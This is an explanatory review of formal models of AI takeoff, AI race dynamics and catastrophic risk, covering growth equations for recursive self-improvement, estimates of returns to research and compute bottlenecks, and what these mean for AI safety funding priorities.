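# Formal models of AI takeoff, competition and risk, and their use in setting research priorities

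## What the models are and how they can guide research funding

Formal models of AI takeoff, competition and risk are equations and games. Economists, game theorists and evolutionary modellers use them to work out how fast artificial intelligence could improve, how the organisations building it would behave meanwhile, and how likely a catastrophe is along the way. People who pay for AI safety research have a practical interest in the answers. They must choose among very different kinds of work, some of it technical and some of it about laws and treaties, without knowing how fast AI will improve or what its developers will do. (A developer is any company, laboratory or state project that builds AI at the frontier of capability.)

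Two calls for proposals illustrate the choice funders face. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. A funder with another $10 million could support either kind of work. If AI goes from assisting researchers to far surpassing human experts within a year, new work on diplomacy may come too late to inform the decisions it was meant for. If developers drop costly precautions whenever a rival gets close, a new technical method may go unused.

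The best guess in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and that it might soon receive as much every year. AI companies are one source of new giving. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. The budget for safety research therefore depends partly on how well AI companies do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety money to two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, began a list of unanswered questions with the possibility that the leading developers lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter wondered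 whether money would matter less in that case anyway.

### Three kinds of model

Growth economists model AI research much like any other industry. The inputs are human labour, computing power, data and the stock of methods already found. The output is the speed of progress, usually progress in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. The models link inputs to output with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else unchanged. If a restaurant takes on 10% more cooks and serves about 5% more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is about 0.5. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw AI research as a diagram of arrows, assign an elasticity to each arrow, and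 multiply the elasticities around a loop to find how strongly progress feeds back on itself. Growth models are the natural tool for studying takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far surpassing human experts.

Game theorists mostly study incentives rather than the technology. They list the players, each player's options, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. They then usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, two shops on one street may both open on Sundays, although both owners would rather have the day off, because a shop that closed alone would lose customers to the other. In a model of an AI race, the players are developers who choose how much care to take, and the first to finish wins the prize. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman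 published an early such model in 2016.

Evolutionary modellers assume that players copy whoever does better, rather than calculate their best move. They start with a population in which players follow different strategies, and each strategy earns a payoff against the others. They use these payoffs to forecast which strategies will spread. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, treats the race as a series of development rounds. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, which costs more and moves it forward more slowly, or UNSAFE. The first team to finish takes a large prize unless a disaster wipes it out, and a disaster is more likely the more often the winner played UNSAFE.

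Every model of risk needs some way to set the chance of disaster. Models that run through calendar time often use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a light bulb, the monthly hazard rate is the chance that a bulb still working this month fails in the next. Small hazards add up over time, so at 2% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 18%.

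Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches data or an assumed scenario. For example, a commuter might adjust the average speed in a travel-time formula until it reproduces last week's journeys. A good match is only limited evidence that the numbers are right, because different numbers can fit equally well. A formula that assumes a fast road and a long wait at traffic lights might fit last week's journeys as well as one that assumes a slow road and no lights. But if the lights were removed, the first would predict a shorter journey and the second would predict no change.

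### Where the models came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than any model of it. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* has Alan Turing suggesting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. The standard statement is by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The term now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good also thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century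 (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good's argument for an explosion has no quantities in it, and "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some scarce input holds the process up.

Economists approached the subject through wages and output. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) presented a growth model in which machines could do human work and firms could buy as many of them as they liked. The machines did not have to be smarter than people, and the model left out the step Good cared about, in which machines design better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that step was decisive. He and Hanson debated it at length, and the institute published the exchange as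 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

In the same year, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) tried to turn the dispute into a question economists could work on. Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Below one, the reaction dies out. Just above one, it grows at a manageable pace, and far above one, it explodes. The corresponding number for AI would be the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky attributed the middle case to Hanson, with some hesitation, and argued for the explosive one. He also asked everyone in the dispute to write down their growth curves and say which historical facts would refute them. He hoped only for a handful of crude yes-or-no answers, and thought the main benefit would be making hidden assumptions explicit.

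Later economists took up much of this programme but left out the nuclear physics. Cunningham and colleagues trace their own literature to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as contributing to the production of ideas as well as goods.

The evolutionary work began with a research agenda that Han and colleagues published in 2019 with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. They objected that teams in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model never adapt to what they see others do, and that the model does not cover rewards or punishments to encourage safe behaviour. They planned to add both. In their preliminary results for two-team races with a large prize, teams that always played UNSAFE took over the population across a wide range of settings. Even tit-for-tat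 players, who open with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move, lost out because the safe first round put them behind.

### Showing that a mechanism can work, and estimating its size

A model can show that a chain of causes would produce an outcome under stated conditions. Researchers need data to determine whether those conditions hold and, if they do, how large the effect is. Readers often assume that a model has answered these questions too, partly because it produces numbers even when it hasn't.

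Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is a good case because the arithmetic fits in a paragraph. His formula for the yearly growth rate *g* of world output is

$$g = \frac{\tau + \alpha h + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

Here τ is the growth of general technology (1% a year in his example), *h* is the growth of the human population (1.5%) and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35% a year, a halving every two years). The elasticities of output with respect to labour, computers and all other capital are α = 0.25, γ = 0.02 and β = 0.5. With these values, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. If machines can do human jobs, firms can buy labour at computer prices, so labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. The numerator then rises from about 0.02 to 0.10, the denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23, and growth rises to 45% a year, a doubling every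 18 months.

Within the model, it is hard to dispute that growth speeds up when firms replace an input that grows slowly with one they can make ever more cheaply. The 45% figure is less certain. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. There, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. In the original version, lowering α to 0.241 only cuts the doubling time to 14 years. Learning from experience pushes the denominator of the fraction close to zero, so a tiny change in any input has an enormous effect on the result, and nobody knows labour's share to three decimal places. Hanson used the original version for his main results and called his estimates conservative.

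Formal models can also show that an intuitive story is unlikely to come true. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas built models in which automation shrinks the economy, but concluded that the conditions they require are probably too extreme to occur.

For AI research that speeds up AI research, the evidence is currently somewhere between those two cases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, finds "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. They say the evidence is mixed on whether computing power would hold it back, and that there is no direct evidence on the effect of slow processes such as long training runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to becoming self-sustaining, meaning that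 it would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. On their calibration, each one-point rise in an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising lately. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own speed, which are weak evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

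### From a model to a funding priority

A funder cares about marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or labour rather than the average unit. The first smoke alarm in a house may save the family, but the tenth adds almost nothing. Models can change a funder's estimate of marginal value by informing their view of when the danger will come, which intervention would change the risk most, what others would do anyway, and which unknown is most worth measuring.

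Timing affects which work is worth funding. A programme that trains doctoral students produces results in perhaps five years, so it does little good if most of the hazard falls in the next three. If takeoff is short, work that is ready before it begins is also more valuable. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Yudkowsky singled out the steepness of the curve near human-level ability as a question that matters for policy, because it determines whether the world has time to react. This use of the models depends heavily on the size of their estimates. The possibility of a fast takeoff justifies some insurance against it, but is little help in deciding how to split a budget between work that matures next year and work that matures in 2032.

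A model also lets its user change one input at a time and see how the risk changes. Race models are useful for this because they include things a policy could affect, such as the size of the prize, the odds of getting caught and the speed gained by cutting corners. Han and colleagues concluded from tit-for-tat's failure that, if reciprocity cannot keep a race safe, measures that act on the speed of development matter more. A funder who believed the result would favour those measures over voluntary codes that rely on good behaviour being returned. The result comes from a model with two teams, three strategies and no data, so it is more useful for suggesting which measures to study than for ranking them. A policy can also change how developers behave. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through cases in which a developer responds to better safety methods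 by taking more risk, which can cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even increase the overall risk.

The value of a grant also depends on how other funders respond to it. The September 2026 post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* starts from the observation that AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work, since harm brings lawsuits, regulation and a bad reputation. In its simple model, companies fund this work until the last dollar spent on safety earns them as much as the last dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for the same kind of work, the company can cut its own spending, so the total hardly changes. This effect, called displacement, would favour grants for work that no company has a commercial reason to do. The post's examples are policy advocacy, methods for verifying treaties and more ambitious technical research. The reasoning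 is sound, but how much companies cut back is an empirical question, and the post offers no measurement of it.

The remaining use of a model is to identify what its user most needs to know. By Yudkowsky's strict test, information has value only if it might change what somebody does. The arrival date of powerful AI is a poor target for modelling by that test, although everyone would like to know it, because a model that multiplies many uncertain quantities will mostly show that the date is uncertain. The strength of the feedback loop in AI research looks more promising, because it bears on policy and developers already hold much of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI itself produces. Chan and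 colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report figures like these in a standard form and funding outside bodies to measure them.

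## How AI research that improves AI could speed itself up

Yudkowsky wanted to know the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. Economists now ask about two exponents in a growth equation. Chan and colleagues, like most economists who model AI research, start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers at work, human or AI), and *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

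$$g = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A developer can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once, and the next improvement will probably take more work. If β is 1 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate of *A* halves every time *A* doubles. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Researchers often duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, so economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress.

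A developer that wants a steady growth rate therefore has to keep expanding its research. The top of the fraction must rise as fast as the bottom, which happens when *A* grows by λ/β percent for each percent of growth in *E*. This ratio, *r* = λ/β, is the returns to research. If *r* is 1.4, a 10% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 14%.

### When AI supplies the effort

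Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the developer finds a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

$$g = \frac{(kA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$$

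If λ is smaller than β, so that *r* is below 1, growth slows as *A* rises but never quite stops. If the two exponents are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is larger, every improvement raises the growth rate, even with no new chips and no people.

The step from *A* to *E* is simplest when AI gets cheaper to run. When AI gets cheaper to train, the developer gets a better system but no extra copies. Chan and colleagues treat the improvement as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, and admit that this is "potentially questionable".

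In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the same condition in terms of past growth rates. If AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing, *r* is above 1. Once effort starts growing as fast as the software improves, progress should accelerate.

How soon the growth of *A* accelerates depends on the gap λ − β. Chan and colleagues use a gap of 0.39, based on historical data on three areas of AI research. With that gap, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The growth rate is ten times higher after log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, when *A* is about 370 times its starting value.

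To turn doublings into months, let *g*₀ be the growth rate at the start. Solving the equation gives the growth rate at time *t*:

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1-(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0 t}$$

Growth is ten times faster when the denominator has fallen to 0.1, so *t* = 0.9/((λ − β)*g*₀). Suppose *A* would double every 4.5 months if its initial growth rate stayed constant. Then *g*₀ is ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month, and growth is ten times faster after 0.9/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 15 months. Chan and colleagues get 17 months because they assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months with the acceleration included, which implies a slightly lower *g*₀.

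The gap of 0.39 is the difference between a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. That λ looks odd, because it means that doubling the researchers would more than double the speed, whereas duplicated work would make the speed less than double. Capping λ at 1 while keeping *r* the same shrinks the gap to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes 12 doublings and 21 months. With a gap of 0.05 it would take 66 doublings, and *A* would almost certainly reach some physical limit first. An *r* just above 1 is therefore weak evidence about whether society would notice the acceleration.

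### Why full automation is not enough

In the equation above, AI does all the research, yet its growth still slows whenever *r* is below 1. Machines able to design better machines therefore might not set off an explosion, although Good took it for granted that they would. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, every AI system designs a better successor, but each doubling of *A* takes 41% longer than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes eight and a half years.

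Even if *r* is below 1, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration, automation could still cause a large burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Frontier companies now employ thousands. At λ = 0.5, a sudden thousandfold increase in research effort would make progress about 32 times faster. Progress would then slow, but *A* would have risen a thousandfold by the time it returned to its old pace. That rise would take about 13 months, compared with 45 months at the old pace. The size of the initial jump therefore matters as well as *r* to people who worry mainly about having time to react.

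### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues do not commit themselves to fixed exponents. Their diagram of AI research has two loops that lead from algorithmic efficiency back to the rate of new improvements. In one, the methods already found make the next ones harder or easier to find. The elasticity of this self-feedback loop is 1 − β. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding the two results gives the total feedback:

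$$(1-\beta) + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Here ε_{C,A} is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency, and ε_{Ȧ,C} is the percentage gain in the speed of improvement from 1% more capability. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum exceeds one, because the growth rate is *dA/dt* divided by *A*, which rises only if a 1% increase in *A* raises *dA/dt* by more than 1%.

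For example, let β be 0.8, so that the self-feedback loop is 0.2. Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable on some index, and that 1% more capability speeds up improvements by 0.3%. The core loop is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and adding the self-feedback loop gives a total of 0.8, so progress fades. If better research agents raise the 0.3 to 0.45, the core loop becomes 0.9 and the total 1.1, so progress accelerates. People might still be doing a good part of the research at that point, so self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation. Full automation is not sufficient either, because acceleration depends on how strongly research responds to better AI.

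*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar threshold, based on a single number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Its model also covers several developers at once. When improvements spread between organisations, the field as a whole can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. A regulator who tested companies separately might then find them all below the threshold and miss the acceleration.

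### Weak links

The elasticities in these loops need not stay constant. They fall when research depends on something that AI cannot supply, such as human judgement or chips for experiments. Economists usually represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies one to AI research:

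$$R = \left(\frac{\alpha^{1+\rho}}{X^{\rho}} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^{1+\rho}}{L^{\rho}}\right)^{-1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\sigma}-1$$

*R* is total research output, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, *X* is the amount of AI labour (measured in human-researcher equivalents), and *L* is the number of human researchers. The formula applies when AI labour is plentiful enough that people work only on the tasks AI can't do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is below 1, too little work on one task limits total output, however much is done on the others.

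At σ = 0.5, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to *R* = 1/(α²/*X* + (1 − α)²/*L*). If AI can do 90% of the tasks and the human workforce counts as one unit, ten units of AI labour give 11 times the output of people alone. A hundred units give 55 times and a thousand give 93 times, with an upper limit of 100 times. At ten units, another 1% of AI labour raises output by 0.89%. At a thousand units it adds only 0.07%, so the feedback loop has almost disappeared. Charles Jones calls the tasks AI can't do weak links, because strengthening the other links in a chain doesn't stop the weakest one from breaking.

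Because of weak links, Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation in their 2017 paper as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli finds that automation can stop short of that if it advances fast enough. In the example, going from 90% of tasks to 99% raises the ceiling on output from 100 to 10,000. Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks in proportion to *A*^−μ, while the AI labour obtained from each chip grows in proportion to *A*^η. An explosion then requires both

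$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The left condition concerns efficiency and is Chan and colleagues' *r* > 1 with one extra exponent. If only this condition holds, the developer has ever more AI workers, but they all wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. The right condition concerns capability. If only this condition holds, AI can do nearly everything, but a fixed number of AI workers is spread over more and more tasks. Rapid progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for slow progress in the other, and Tadepalli's calibration suggests efficiency is more likely to fall short.

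This corrects the simpler equation, which treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. As Tadepalli points out, the simpler equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model still treats quantity and quality as interchangeable within a single task, which is more plausible. But it covers only the computing power that runs AI workers and omits the chips needed for experiments and training.

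Those chips could be weak links too. If AI researchers become a hundred times more numerous and the stock of chips for experiments stays the same, each can run only a hundredth as many tests. Training can also be a limit, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training computing power. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer buys more chips. They grant that past methods may suit large runs only because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that would fit. A developer short of chips might look for methods that work in smaller runs.

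Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions whether λ can stay constant as the number of researchers explodes. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes and learn from the results in sequence. A project can therefore use only a limited amount of research effort at any moment. Better tools, such as simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise that limit.

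If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If it only keeps pace with technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. Trammell still expects an explosion, and thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experiment logs without any training. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when adding more agents stops helping.

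### Narrow gains and short spurts

An acceleration in AI research may not carry over to AI's other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability is part of the core loop. AI's ability to speed up training code could improve at an accelerating rate while its ability to run a hospital or negotiate a contract improved at an ordinary pace. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on what share of each efficiency gain carries over to it, and on whether that share rises or falls as efficiency grows. The share might fall if, for instance, AI had plenty of data on optimising software but very little on running hospitals.

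Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably include mathematics and software along with AI research, because a computer can check the answers quickly. A narrow acceleration would be less disruptive than a general explosion but not necessarily safe, since breaking into computer systems is also a software skill. Narrow progress could also become broad if an AI working only to improve its benchmark scores happened to discover a much better way of learning.

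The acceleration may also be short. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them. The computing costs of the parts add up, so overall efficiency follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose each part accounts for half the cost at first, with *A*₁ = *A*₂ = 2 and *A* = 1. If AI makes the second part ten times more efficient, *A* rises to 1.8. If AI makes it a thousand times more efficient, *A* rises to just under 2, and it stays below 2 until somebody improves the first part. Someone who measured the loop early in this process would see rapid, AI-driven gains just before they ran out. Gains can also run out because a method is close to its own limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

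Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster. It may help less with the basic design of models, where testing a new idea takes a lot of resources. Researchers could better tell a spurt from a lasting acceleration if they knew which kinds of algorithms AI is improving, as well as how fast algorithms are improving overall.

### Loops through revenue and hardware

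The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. In reality, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with many research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

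When several stocks grow at once, such as algorithms, chips and data, one elasticity is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues apply a general result from Davidson and colleagues, arranging the elasticities in a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage change in how fast one stock accumulates when another is 1% larger. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, and progress accelerates if it exceeds one.

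In their application, the strengths of the loops are added, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds one. Suppose the core loop has 0.8 of the strength it would need to sustain an acceleration alone. Suppose also that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.5%, that the developer's purchases of training chips rise in proportion to revenue, and that 1% more computing power for training makes AI 0.6% more capable. The loop through revenue then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 1.1, so progress accelerates although neither loop could sustain this alone. If the strength of the loop through revenue were above one, progress could accelerate through spending alone, even if AI contributed nothing to research.

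These loops make an eventual acceleration more likely, but they are weaker evidence for one that happens within months. Software improvements can be used almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. The loop also depends on investors, who currently fund most of the developers' spending. Their optimism can keep it going before the revenue arrives, but a loss of confidence could interrupt it while the technology was still improving.

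In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Weak links do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, which fits Tadepalli's finding for AI research alone. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of full automation, are more cautious. They conclude that automating the production of goods would dramatically raise growth, and that automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

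### Progress in steps

In the worked example, the accelerating version of the growth equation makes *A* infinite after less than 17 months, under two months after the tenfold speed-up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody in the field expects this to happen, and asks what would have to be true for a real process to move towards that outcome.

Part of the answer is that the equation allows only a power of *A*. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β.) When the power is above one, the growth rate keeps rising and *A* always reaches infinity at a finite date. But if *dA/dt* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises without limit while *A* stays finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if *A* counts AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number. This result requires a rather special formula,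 though, and Ord's more important point is about time.

A developer designs an AI system, trains it and uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. In a toy model from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many can finish before any given date, so *A* never becomes infinite, however large the gains are.

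This matters well before *A* reaches infinity. At the end of the worked example, *A* is doubling about every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Redoing the calculation in fixed three-month steps, with each step's gain set by the value of *A* at its start, makes *A* about 13 times its starting value after 15 months, instead of 370 times, and delays the tenfold speed-up from 15 months to 27. Real developers also improve their systems between training runs, so the true figures could lie anywhere between the two calculations. The 12-month difference is still a long time for anyone trying to get a safety method or a treaty ready.

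Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts at a steady human pace, then speeds up as AI takes over research and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress settles at a much faster steady pace, and it eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit might come from the laws of physics, or much earlier from the kind of chip in use or a lack of training data. Limits on growth don't make the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew any further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

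Ord recommends that developers report their generation times, and is sceptical about inferring an explosion from feedback measured over any short period. A total elasticity above one this year is some evidence for a coming explosion, and a value below one is some evidence against it, but the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of *A* that nobody has reached. A popular measure of AI capability, the length of task in human working time that a system can complete, can also mislead. It could go to infinity simply because the system had become perfectly reliable at a limited range of computer tasks, even though other systems could still be far more capable. Existing measures of AI capability are also too rough to detect the small differences in feedback that, near the threshold, separate an explosion from a slowdown.

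## What measurements say about the strength of the feedback loop

Nobody has measured the whole feedback loop in AI research at once. Economists estimate it in parts, and Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that each part has its own factor:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *r* is the returns to research, ε_{R,C} is the percentage gain in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable, and ε_{C,A} is the percentage gain in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues consider ε_{C,A} the best measured of the three. The data on *r* are poor, and there are almost none on ε_{R,C}.

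### Returns to research

To estimate *r*, a researcher needs to know how much effort went into a field and how much its algorithms improved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling, and takes improvement from existing estimates of how fast each field's algorithms became more efficient. Its central estimates of *r* run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. All are above 1, so on these figures AI progress would speed itself up once AI did all the research.

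The uncertainty is large, though. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade. One reason for the uncertainty is that existing studies report only an average rate of improvement for each field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady. With so little data, they used a Bayesian method, whose results also depend on the researcher's starting assumptions.

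The method comes from *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). Their data were much better for computer chess, where ratings track the strength of the Stockfish program over time, and they estimated *r* for chess at 0.825. Their median estimates for other kinds of software were above 1, but they called their conclusions tentative. A chess program is a poor guide to language models, but it is uncomfortable that the estimate based on the best data is below the threshold of 1.

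Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on counting papers. For OpenAI since late 2022, they divided the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. In continuous yearly rates, efficiency grew by 1.1 (roughly a tripling), computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They put computing power's share of research spending at about two-thirds and weighted the inputs accordingly:

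$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate is just under the threshold, but it could be too high or too low. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that dividing growth rates in this way probably overstated *r* substantially in chess. But the calculation leaves out academic research, which OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise *r*.

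Chan and colleagues point out another bias. Training runs grew enormously over the same years, and some of the ideas credited with progress would have helped little with fewer chips. *r* would therefore be lower than the historical figures if the stock of chips were fixed. But most estimates ignore improvements made after the initial training, such as better use of tools, and counting these could raise *r*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, judged the evidence on software research inconclusive but thought explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for. That is still a fair reading of the estimates of *r*.

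### Chips for experiments

The estimates of *r* describe what happens when total research effort grows, but automation multiplies only the labour, not the computing power. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, as in the OpenAI calculation, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of *r* by three, which puts every central estimate below 1. Only the top of the interval for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

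This correction assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how much more of it each developer used per employee in response. A strong response suggests that a developer can easily replace one input with the other. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

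They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn only from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments become more expensive as the largest runs grow, even though each unit of computation gets cheaper. When they used the number of these experiments as the input, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the shortage of experiments either, because they increase the output of the chips used for experiments and the chips used for frontier training in the same proportion.

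The result therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier, and 27 data points are too few to settle that. The statistical evidence slightly favours the pessimistic case, in which they must. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate unchanged, but it reversed the conclusion.

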